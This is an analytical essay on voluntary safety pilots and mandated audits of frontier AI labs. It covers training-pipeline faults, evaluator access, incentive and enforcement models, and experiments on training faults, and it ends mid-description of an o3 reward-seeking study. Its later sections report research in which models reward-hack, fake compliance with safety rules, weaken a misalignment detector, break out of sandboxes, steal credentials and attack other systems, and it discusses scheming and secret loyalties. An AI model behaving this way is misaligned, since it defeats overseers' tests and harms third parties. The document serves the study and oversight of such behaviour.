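# Voluntary Safety Pilots and Mandated Audits of AI Labs: Incentives, Enforcement and the Record So Far

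## What voluntary pilots and mandated audits are

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside evaluators are organisations, independent of a lab to a stated degree, that test its models or examine its safety practices. They can gain access to a lab's private systems in two ways. In a voluntary pilot, the lab agrees by contract or invitation to an examination of limited length and may decline to repeat it. In a mandated audit, a law requires the examination and sets a penalty for refusing or obstructing it.

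Nearly all outside scrutiny of frontier labs has been voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most of it relied on public information and products. When labs did give access to private material, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Legislatures have since begun to mandate audits, and Illinois's SB 315 requires them from 2028. What voluntary pilots and mandated audits can catch depends a good deal on how labs make models, because some faults arise early in development and are hard to see in the product.

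### The training pipeline and its faults

The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model, including the records that a lab keeps along the way. It starts with data selection and pre-training, in which the lab gathers and filters a huge body of text and code, then trains a network to predict what comes next in it. This gives the model most of its general knowledge. Careless filtering can leave in material that the lab meant to exclude, and someone who controls a source can plant documents that teach the model a hidden habit. Test questions can also leak in, which OpenAI lists as contamination, and the model then scores well because it has already seen the answers. To help trace these problems, a lab can keep an inventory of which sources went in, which filters ran and which version of the dataset was used in each run. An inventory won't expose a skilfully planted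 document by itself, but without one an investigator has little to start from. Outsiders can do some of this checking. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration project that looked for dangerous knowledge about specific biological agents, as stand-ins for worse pathogens.

Fine-tuning comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, some of which earlier models may have written. If a batch of examples is bad, the model learns bad behaviour directly from it. This fault is probably the easiest to trace, because the lab can compare two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and read the data used between them.

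Reinforcement learning is harder to police. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored highly. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model trained to judge answers. For example, a coding task might give one point when the program passes its tests and nothing otherwise. If honest attempts pass three times in ten and attempts that delete the failing test pass every time, deletion becomes more common, because training depends only on the score. The average score climbs from 0.3 towards 1 while the model gets no better at programming. Earning a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

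Here the task left a loophole open. A grader can also be wrong, for instance by failing correct answers that lack some detail the task never mentioned. The score curve doesn't distinguish either fault from honest progress, so finding them requires checking the rollouts (the full transcripts of the model's attempts, with their scores attached) and the grader's code and its history of changes. Labs also collect warning signs themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of an RL run and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify it. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that models penalised for cheating during training sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

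When something goes wrong during a training run, a lab may fix the grader, return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training from there, or add data meant to overwrite the unwanted behaviour. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, cautions that although each repair may be reasonable, a lab that keeps adjusting until the warning signs disappear may have trained away the signs without fixing the problem. Only a log of what the developers saw, what they changed and when would reveal this.

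A missing log is the hardest fault to deal with, because an auditor can't read records that the lab didn't keep or hand over. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that a lab has disclosed every relevant system, run and process. One partial remedy is to compare the computing that a lab declares with what its machines logged. If the declared runs account for only 90 of 100 logged units, the lab has to explain the other ten. This comparison can reveal an undisclosed run, but it can't show why an engineer swapped a dataset.

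### Four kinds of outside examination

In the most familiar kind of examination, evaluators give a finished or nearly finished model tasks and scenarios to learn what it can do and how it behaves. For tests of GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and selected results of its own. Evaluators often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

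More days would not remove the deeper limit. Apollo Research is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers never intended. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it judges well when to act on those goals and its reasoning is too opaque for people to work out how it would have acted in other situations. A checkpoint from earlier in training might fail one of those conditions and expose the scheming. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to justify looking.

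In a second kind of outside work, a reviewer reads the lab's own risk report, which argues that its models are safe enough, and judges whether the evidence supports that argument. Some of these reviews are fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the report itself. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, went further with an earlier Anthropic report. It read unredacted internal material and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which the argument rested. Such a checklist is useful because it commits the company to an answer, but the reviewer is still relying on the company's word.

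Examining the training pipeline means going behind both the model and the report. Apollo Research divides the work according to what the evaluator handles:

- Checkpoint tests put questions to saved copies from during the run. The lab can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or give the evaluator direct access so that each result can shape the next test.
- Data inspections cover fine-tuning examples, RL tasks, graders and rollouts. They reveal whether bad behaviour actually earned reward in training, which a checkpoint test can't establish.
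- Process reviews cover the log of interventions.

Data inspections expose a lab's most valuable secrets, because inspectors can't interpret rollouts without knowing the training objective, several technical settings, and whether the lab discards bad attempts or gives them low scores. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old runs, or with only the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

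A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. Many labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they will test for and how they will respond. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework would control the risk if fully followed. The auditor might turn each promise into a list of specific controls and check them individually, using documents, interviews and technical systems. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for voluntary checks and "audit" mostly for those required by law, but others use the terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for outside work that verifies a lab's claims and also judges its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to private information.

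It is disputed whether anyone can yet audit AI labs to the standard the word "audit" suggests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because labs don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They consider the upper two of their four levels of assurance unattainable for now, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The objection applies most strongly to verdicts on overall risk, and less to more ordinary checks, such as whether a lab kept a log or ran a test it had promised to run.

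### Arrangements in order of legal force

Any of these examinations can be based on a promise, a contract or a statute. The table is ordered from the weakest legal basis to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who can end it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own pledge | The company | The company, whenever it likes | Criticism and lost trust |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, often at a government's invitation | Each signatory, for itself | Criticism, including from the other signatories |
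| Contract with an evaluator | Lab and evaluator together | Either party as the terms allow, or both by letting it expire | The wronged party can stop work or bring a claim; the public can't |
| Code backed by law | A public authority; companies then choose whether to sign | A company can leave the code but not the law behind it | A regulator can ask whether the company has met the underlying legal duty |
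| Mandated audit | A legislature | The legislature, or a court that strikes the law down | A legal penalty |

A company can easily rewrite its own pledge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays one critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The complaint concerns the third version of the company's scaling policy, its main safety framework. When companies pledge jointly, others witness the promise, but little else changes. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR described the steps as voluntary.

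A contract binds only its parties, and only until it ends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. When such a term ends, the lab can decline another without breaching the contract.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI belongs in the fourth row. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation to large developers but does not require it. As an example of a true mandate, Homewood and colleagues cite a different European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires certain online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits.

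A voluntary pilot can give outside reviewers more access than a mandated audit. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk staff, though no law required it to. Auditors under a mandate could easily see less if the law requires them to check only whether a company has followed its published framework.

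### Five questions for comparing them

An arrangement's legal label is of little help in comparing it with others, so a comparison needs to cover five things: what the evaluator can see, who chooses and pays the evaluator, who controls publication, what happens after a bad finding, and whether the arrangement lasts.

An evaluator's access depends partly on what the lab withholds. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers its assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The material Anthropic withholds from METR includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. An evaluator can find a broken grader without knowing the architecture, but would struggle to do so without the rollouts.

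Who chooses and pays an evaluator affects its independence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but labs give it model access and computing credit, and METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team and selects which employees the team may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on that. An evaluator that meets only chosen employees may never learn, for example, that a log wasn't kept.

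Two contract terms govern what an evaluator can publish. A redaction right lets the lab remove material from a report before it appears. An attestation is the lab's formal confirmation of a fact that the evaluator learned informally and wants to publish. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include both. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not report what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused an attestation and how redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. Readers can then give less weight to a report with disclosed omissions. A full veto is a cruder form of control. Anthropic held one over the review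 by Jurkovic and colleagues, who reported that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

Homewood and colleagues set out a range of responses to bad findings. Their "minimalist" option delays nothing, so a lab could release a model the day after it failed its review. The option at the other end of the range holds back certain work until the company complies in every area. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argued that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. Publicity can partly substitute for that authority, provided that the evaluator is free to publish.

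### Durability

A commitment is durable, as the term is used here, if it stays in force at its original strength after keeping it begins to hurt the company, for example by delaying a release, producing an embarrassing finding or requiring the company to share a secret while competitors share nothing. Original strength matters because companies can weaken a commitment without withdrawing it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that evaluators would have employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that in the judgement of thezvi, who still welcomed them and hoped they would lead to the full access Altman pledged.

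A promise that has cost nothing so far tells an observer very little about durability, and a little arithmetic explains why. Imagine two sorts of company. A steadfast one keeps its promise under pressure nine times in ten, a fair-weather one only twice in ten, and an observer starts out thinking each equally likely. While the promise is cheap, both sorts keep it. Watching a company keep it therefore moves the observer nowhere: the chance that it is steadfast was 50% and stays 50%, after one year or after five. Now let the promise become expensive. If the company keeps it, the chance rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the company breaks it, the chance drops to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever both sorts behave alike in easy times. (A company that breaks even a cheap promise has, of course, told the observer plenty.)

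Apollo Research argues that checks on training can run alongside the training itself and so, unlike tests of the final model, need not delay a release. That makes them easier for a lab to accept, but it also means that a voluntary pilot of such checks could continue for years without the kind of pressure that would show whether the lab was committed to it. Even without that pressure, a pilot may not be renewed. After an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said only that METR "tentatively" planned a similar one later in the year.

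## When a lab gains from an outside check of its training: the theory

### A training fault as a product defect

A lab sells what it trains, so a fault in training often becomes a fault in the product. If a coding model deletes failing tests, customers may switch to a competitor, and the lab has wasted the computing time that trained the model to do so. The lab therefore has a selfish reason to find the fault, whatever the law requires. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* lists an older version of this argument, from environmental economics, among the explanations for companies' voluntary environmental work: pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case cutting pollution also cuts costs.

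A lab's own staff can look for faults, so an outsider is worth inviting only to find what they would miss. They could miss a lot, because the people who built a grader may share the assumption that left a loophole in it. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those were tests of models, though, so they are only indirect evidence of what outsiders would find in graders and training data.

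A lab also bears some of the damage its model does to its customers, because they will pay less for a riskier model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency's reputation, for example, might suffer when its chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency will pay more for a model that is less likely to do this, so the provider profits from safety training even if it is never liable for an accident.

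But the two sides bargain over the fee, so the provider gets only part of the gain. In a made-up example, $30 million of safety training would be worth $10 million to each of five agencies, and the provider could capture half of that value. It would collect $25 million, less than the training costs, so it would skip the training even though the agencies would gain $50 million in total. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks, where customers' fees would presumably reflect even less of the damage.

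### Where the lab's interest ends

Much of the harm from a faulty model can fall on people who never bought it. A model that helps a stranger plan an attack may work perfectly for every paying customer. Labs would suffer in a large enough disaster too, but that still gives them too little reason for care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a group of labs in which a catastrophe at one ruins them all. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and Gan's model leaves out losses to people with no stake in a lab.

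A check may delay a release while rivals keep selling. Evaluators who read rollouts and training settings may also leak what they learn, perhaps by taking a job elsewhere. Both would hurt the lab, but a rival gains part of what the lab loses, so society loses less than the lab does. Gan even finds that if each lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace that suits them jointly, because none could get ahead. Gan adds that in practice publication would be late and incomplete and would reach foreign rivals.

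Publishing findings gives an advantage to labs that don't look for faults. A published finding may drive away the examined lab's customers and bring lawsuits, while a rival with the same fault but no evaluator has no published finding to answer for.

Other faults do the lab no harm, and some might even raise its profits, such as a model's tendency to steer users towards its maker's other products. A more alarming possibility is a secret loyalty, where a model has been trained to advance one party's interests whenever it can. *AI Integrity*, a report on model tampering by the research institute IAPS, concludes that market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the defences, which include audits of training data and tamper-proof logs.

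The favoured party could be a powerful customer. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the US think tank FAI, considers the executive branch of the US government. It buys models (four labs signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each), grants export licences for chips and brings antitrust cases. A lab might tilt a model towards an administration's preferences before anyone asked. The government's own evaluators are also part of the executive branch, which has no incentive to search for loyalty to itself.

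Dillingham and colleagues suggest that a lab may want an independent check because officials have less reason to press for a planted loyalty if the lab can truthfully reply that evaluators would find it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an evaluator that doesn't answer to those officials and is able to detect a planted loyalty.

### The lab's sum and society's

A small model helps compare these interests. Let q be the chance that training has left a serious fault that the lab's own staff missed, and d the chance that an outside check finds it. If the fault remains, the lab loses l, and society as a whole, including the lab, loses L. The check costs c, which covers fees, staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. A published finding costs the lab D. Assume the lab repairs any fault the evaluator finds.

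The check pays off for the lab only when there is a fault and the evaluator finds it, which happens with probability q·d. In that case the lab saves l and loses D. So it invites the check if

q·d·(l − D) > c

and society gains from the check if

q·d·L > c.

The second condition omits D because the sales a lab loses after a bad finding mostly go to its competitors, and its customers have learned something true. Leaving D out is a simplification, as is using the same c in both conditions.

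In this invented example, q = 0.1, d = 0.5, D = $50 million, c = $15 million and L = $2 billion, so q·d = 0.05. The table compares two labs that differ only in how much the lab itself would lose.

| | Lab that would lose $200M | Lab that would lose $500M |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's expected gain before the cost of the check | 0.05 × $150M = $7.5M | 0.05 × $450M = $22.5M |
| Cost of the check | $15M | $15M |
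| Lab's decision | Declines | Accepts |
| Society's expected gain before the cost | 0.05 × $2B = $100M | 0.05 × $2B = $100M |

The dividing line is at l = D + c/(q·d), or $350 million. Society wants the check on both sides of it.

Cutting c, the cost of the check, does more to win over the reluctant lab than giving it a veto over publication, such as Anthropic once held over an outside review. A veto removes D, but D matters only in the one case in twenty in which the evaluator finds something. The lab's expected gain therefore rises only from $7.5 million to $10 million, which is still too little. If the check costs $7 million, the lab accepts without a veto and the public still gets the findings. Evaluators that charge nothing and checks that run alongside training both reduce c.

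If the lab would lose less from the fault (l) than from publicity about it (D), it would turn down even a free check. If the fault makes the lab money, l is negative and the gap is even wider.

Such a lab may still want credit for inviting a check. Suppose that merely announcing one is worth $20 million in goodwill, and that the lab would lose only $40 million from the fault. A serious check at d = 0.5 leaves it $4.5 million ahead, while a check that can't find anything leaves it $5 million ahead, so it prefers the useless one. The lab with $500 million at stake would give up $22.5 million by choosing the useless check. An observer therefore learns little about a lab's motives from the invitation itself, and more from whether the lab gave the evaluators enough time and material to succeed.

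The lab's expected gain also depends on its own estimate of q. If the $500 million lab believes its chance of a hidden fault is 2% rather than 10%, its expected gain drops to $4.5 million and it declines the check. Brundage and colleagues give both developers' limited understanding of the risks and bad incentives as reasons why internal evaluation falls short. In this example, misjudging the risk is enough on its own to prevent the check.

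### What a fine would have to be

A law can change the lab's decision by making refusal expensive. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of how governments get businesses to comply, sets out the usual reasoning, in which a firm compares the cost of complying, c, with the chance of being caught, p, multiplied by the fine, F. Refusing has a higher expected cost than complying when p·F > c.

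If a lab that skips the $15 million check has a 5% chance of being caught, a hypothetical $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $50,000, so the lab skips the check. A hypothetical $1.2 billion fine has an expected cost of $60 million, so the lab complies. For a lab that expects no benefit from the check, complying becomes less expensive once the fine exceeds $300 million. The lab in the table that declines already expects $7.5 million from the check, so its threshold is $150 million.

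The smaller fine wouldn't deter a lab even if detection were certain, because the fine costs $1 million and complying costs $15 million. With the larger fine, the odds of detection matter a great deal. They should be high for open refusal, since a missing audit report is easy to notice. A figure like 5% is more plausible for quieter evasion, such as leaving a training run off the list given to the auditor.

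Demanding more of labs can also backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Viscusi and Zeckhauser's result that as a standard tightens, the firms that comply perform better, but more firms risk not complying, and past some point overall performance falls. In the invented figures, an audit thorough enough to cost $70 million would lead the reluctant lab to return to evasion despite the $1.2 billion fine. Tsoy finds that a compulsory minimum raises safety investment, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which removes the difficulty that p represents.

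### Two labs in a race

Rivalry can keep a lab from getting an outside check even when it would otherwise gain from one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two labs each have $500 million at stake and that the check is worth $7.5 million to each after costs. The check also delays a release, and a lab that delays alone loses $30 million of business to the other. Each cell of the table gives lab A's result first, in millions of dollars.

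| | Lab B checks | Lab B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A checks | 7.5, 7.5 | −22.5, 30 |
| Lab A doesn't check | 30, −22.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the check, and the same goes for B. Both therefore skip it and end up with nothing, though each could have had $7.5 million if both had checked. A rule that bound both would leave both better off, so a lab can sincerely ask for a mandate while declining to act alone. If the check causes no delay, the $30 million drops out of the table and each lab checks voluntarily. Much therefore depends on Apollo Research's claim that checks on training need not delay a release.

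A lab that is already behind may be the first to cut corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two people raced to develop AI. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it, so the players couldn't plan around a known finish. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. A two-player game is very different from a company with a board and investors, but the incentive looks similar.

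Gan's model has the same conflict on a larger scale. Each lab decides how much of its computing to use for making models more capable, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds of winning a commercial prize, relative to a rival, by 2.5. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Two labs put 11% of their computing into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe over that period. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% chance. A common limit chosen for the three labs' joint benefit would cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab kept to that limit, the others would slow down a little and the risk would be 57%.

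Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and adjusts the strength of the contest until three labs race at an assumed speed, so these numbers aren't forecasts, and the model can't show that real labs race for this reason. It does illustrate how much less one lab's restraint can achieve than a rule that binds every lab.

Gan also applies the model to the six companies' White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises audits but sets no limit on speed. When every lab in the model raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing, the labs race faster in response and the risk falls only to 54%. If they also share a limit on speed, the risk falls to 4%. Audits would slow labs down if auditors could hold back a faulty AI model, but the accord does not give them that power.

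### Volunteering to keep a law away

A lab that loses money on a check may still volunteer for one if this makes legislation less likely. Segerson and Miceli studied this bargain between regulators and polluters in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If the two sides fail to agree on voluntary measures, legislation may follow. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, and the firm generally has to do more when legislation is more likely.

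The reluctant lab, which would lose $7.5 million on the check, fits this account. If a law would cost it $40 million more than a voluntary pilot, it should volunteer when the pilot lowers the chance of the law passing by more than about 19 percentage points. Once the bill has failed, the pilot can no longer lower that chance, so the lab declines again.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, look at the people who would have to campaign for the law. Campaigning is expensive, so firms can prevent it by voluntarily doing enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. Under some conditions everyone benefits, because nobody pays for a political fight. The three tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. Applied to AI labs, the idea implies that a well-publicised pilot could satisfy legislators while examining much less than a law would have required.

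The threat works less well on a whole industry. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows this with two identical firms that must together cut emissions from 20 units to 16 or face a tax. If each cuts two units, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64. So when one firm refuses to cut, the other does best to make the whole cut itself, earning $84 instead of $64, while the firm that refused free-rides.

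A few AI labs could similarly host evaluators while others benefited from the absence of a law. The result would be worse than with pollution, because one firm's extra cut in emissions makes up for another's inaction, but finding a broken grader at one lab does not fix graders at other labs.

A voluntary scheme isn't always a sign that a law is close. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers governments that offer such schemes because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. The White House accord could be read as a step towards a law or as a substitute for one. It includes a statement that codifying its steps in law may make sense over time, which is a rather weak threat.

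### What silence reveals

The economic theory of voluntary disclosure gives another reason to expect openness without a law. Suppose four labs have models worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 a month to customers. Customers can't tell the models apart, so they will pay the average, $70, for any of them. The best two labs gain by letting an evaluator prove what their models are worth. Customers then expect the remaining models to be worth $50 on average, so the lab with the $60 model gains by doing the same. Only the worst lab stays silent, and customers can infer from this that its model is the worst.

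This chain breaks if disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs $15, the $60 lab would keep only $45 after proving its worth, so it stays silent and collects $50. The chain also breaks if customers don't know whether a silent lab has anything to disclose. A lab that has never let anyone examine its graders can truthfully claim to know of no fault in them, which gives it a reason not to look. Apollo Research's right to report refused attestations is valuable because it lets readers interpret OpenAI's silence.

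Repeated sales may encourage honesty. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, finds that a monopolist may skimp on environmental quality if it deals with customers only once, but may provide better quality over repeated sales to build a reputation. This incentive should work for AI faults that customers run into every week, but it is hard to see it working for a hidden loyalty that affects a model's behavior once in several years.

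### Escalating sanctions

People in companies have motives besides profit. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on interviews and inspections showing that managers quite often took costly steps to comply with rules that nobody enforced, because they thought it right or simply because it was the law. They also heard many good intentions that managers didn't act on. They conclude that calculating firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, and that a regulator who mostly punishes will insult conscientious firms and lose their goodwill.

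They propose tit for tat, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, punishes a firm that cheats, and returns to persuasion once the firm complies. The regulator keeps a pyramid of sanctions in reserve, running from persuasion and warnings through civil and criminal penalties to the loss of a licence. The tougher the sanction at the top, the less often the regulator should have to use it.

One of the middle steps, which Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, would suit AI labs fairly well, since many have already written their own safety frameworks. Each company writes its rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company then runs its own inspections, while the agency checks that the inspectors are independent and punishes violations. If managers overrule the head of compliance, that person must report it to the agency or face criminal charges. Ayres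 and Braithwaite observe that companies may be better able than government to regulate themselves but are "not necessarily more willing". Enforced self-regulation would use the lab's superior knowledge without relying entirely on its goodwill.

Scholz shows in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that tit for tat works only if firms care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain from evasion. A lab that expected to win the race within a year might not care enough. The regulator must also notice the cheating, which is difficult when a lab can leave a training run out of its disclosures.

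*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) raises further problems. Gradual escalation may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator might have to begin near the top of the pyramid. Competition may influence companies far more than any regulator does. And a constant threat of punishment can keep cooperation at the bottom from being truly voluntary. The first two points apply with some force to frontier labs. A regulator could still start gently with faults a lab can repair, such as a poor log or a grader with a loophole, but these points count against giving a lab several warnings about a model that may already be dangerous.

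### The case against mandates

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. The parent company of one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited sent three inspectors there twice a year, without warning, for over a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that pay packages at AI labs keep growing, and an AI regulator would have to compete with those labs for staff. This is a strong objection to government inspectors, but a weaker one to a law that requires labs to admit independent specialists.

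Rules also go out of date because training methods change quickly. A statute that described today's graders in detail might not cover whatever replaced them. Legislators can avoid this by requiring access and records in general terms, but that leaves more room to argue about what the lab must hand over.

Detailed rules also encourage firms to comply with the letter of the rules but not their purpose. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a cycle in which firms exploit loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. An audit can become a list of documents to produce, which makes it less likely to find a fault.

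The earlier figures give a rough idea of how far an audit's detection rate could fall before a mandate became worse than relying on volunteers. If one lab in five volunteers for a check that finds half of all faults, society's net gain is $85 million. A mandate covering all five labs costs $75 million, so its audits must find more than 16% of faults to do better. Box-ticking would therefore have to be quite severe to make the mandate the worse option, unless the law also led the willing lab to offer less than before.

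Finally, labs may write down less. A US drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff were instructed to "only answer the questions asked" by government inspectors, whereas the company's own inspectors could ask anything and expect an answer. Engineers who know that an auditor with legal powers will read the training log might discuss a doubtful repair aloud and record only that they made it. A law that requires a log can't easily make engineers candid in it. Apollo Research's promise not to report conversations with OpenAI staff without confirmation is inconvenient for readers, but it probably makes those staff more willing to talk.

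This last objection seems the most serious, because sparse records would hamper every later examination, including voluntary ones. But all four objections concern how well a compulsory audit would work, and none gives the lab with $200 million at stake a reason to invite a voluntary one.

### Predictions

The theories make different predictions about what labs will do, and several of these are open to testing.

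- If private interest drives voluntary checks, labs will mostly invite outsiders to look for faults that customers notice, such as reward hacking in coding. A lab that repeatedly paid for searches for secret loyalties, or for dangers that fall only on strangers, would count against this.
- Labs will resist checks that delay releases more than checks that run alongside training, and labs that have fallen behind will be the first to drop them.
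- If the threat of legislation drives voluntary checks, pilots will multiply while a bill looks likely to pass and dwindle after it fails. Pilots that continued at full strength for years after a failed bill would favour the private-interest explanation.
- Where the threat hangs over the whole industry, a few labs will host evaluators and the rest will hold back.
- A fine smaller than the cost of an audit will change little, however strictly a regulator enforces it. A much larger one will end open refusal, and any remaining evasion will move to things that are hard to detect, such as undeclared training runs.
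- If the critics of mandates are right, compulsory audits will produce more reports but fewer serious findings per audit, and training logs will become thinner after the law takes effect. Fuller logs would be good evidence against them.

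## Experiments on training faults and on auditors' ability to find them

Experiments can partly measure how much a hidden training fault would harm a lab and how likely an outsider is to find it. Researchers have mostly studied both by deliberately putting faults into models and observing the results.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, suggests that reward hacking can do a lab more harm than spoiling a coding product. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, researchers told a model how to cheat on its tasks and trained it in real coding environments used to develop Claude, Anthropic's main family of models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the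 model also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary wrongdoers and fake compliance with safety rules, although nobody had trained it to do so.

When researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. A lab that relies on its models to build safety tests could end up with tests that miss such a fault. Further training on human feedback fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in programming, so an evaluator who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

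Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment can't show how often models discover such cheats by themselves. Simply telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the spread from cheating to sabotage and lying, while strict warnings against cheating made the spread worse. Anthropic says it already uses this remedy when it trains Claude. The remedy may weaken a lab's reason to invite outsiders, because it limits the damage from a broken grader even if no one finds the grader.

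Another Anthropic team, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They consider it a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run might produce if the company made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model broke out of its sealed-off environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The team also found no evidence of research sabotage, so that part of the 2025 result may not generalise.

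Labs have their own reasons to prevent this kind of fault, because a lab whose model attacked another company would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to seek the grader's approval rather than fulfil the task's purpose. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both aims lead to the same answers, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), found a way to distinguish them. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

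The researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from the RL training of OpenAI's o3 and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the company's leaders insist on honesty. They fine-tuned the other on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave all the copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then breaking that promise to finish the job.

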